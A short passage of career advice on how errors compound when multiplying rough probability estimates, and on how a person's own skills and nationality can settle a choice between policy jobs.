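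Nobody can estimate a 1-in-20,000 chance accurately enough to tell it from 1 in 10,000. If all four guesses were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the comparison would be wrong by a factor of 3^4, or 81. Independent errors partly cancel out, so if each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three, the comparison is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. 80,000 Hours wants a hundredfold difference before it trusts a ranking for a similar reason.

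She can be much more certain about herself. If she is British, she has almost no chance of getting most American federal jobs, however important they are. If she has drafted statutes for ten years, her chance with the state law might be 1 in 40, which makes it five times better than the treaty. If she speaks Mandarin and has negotiated arms control agreements, the treaty might be five times better. She could also call the state office to ask whether it has other good candidates, which might tell her more than another month of estimating the odds of a treaty.
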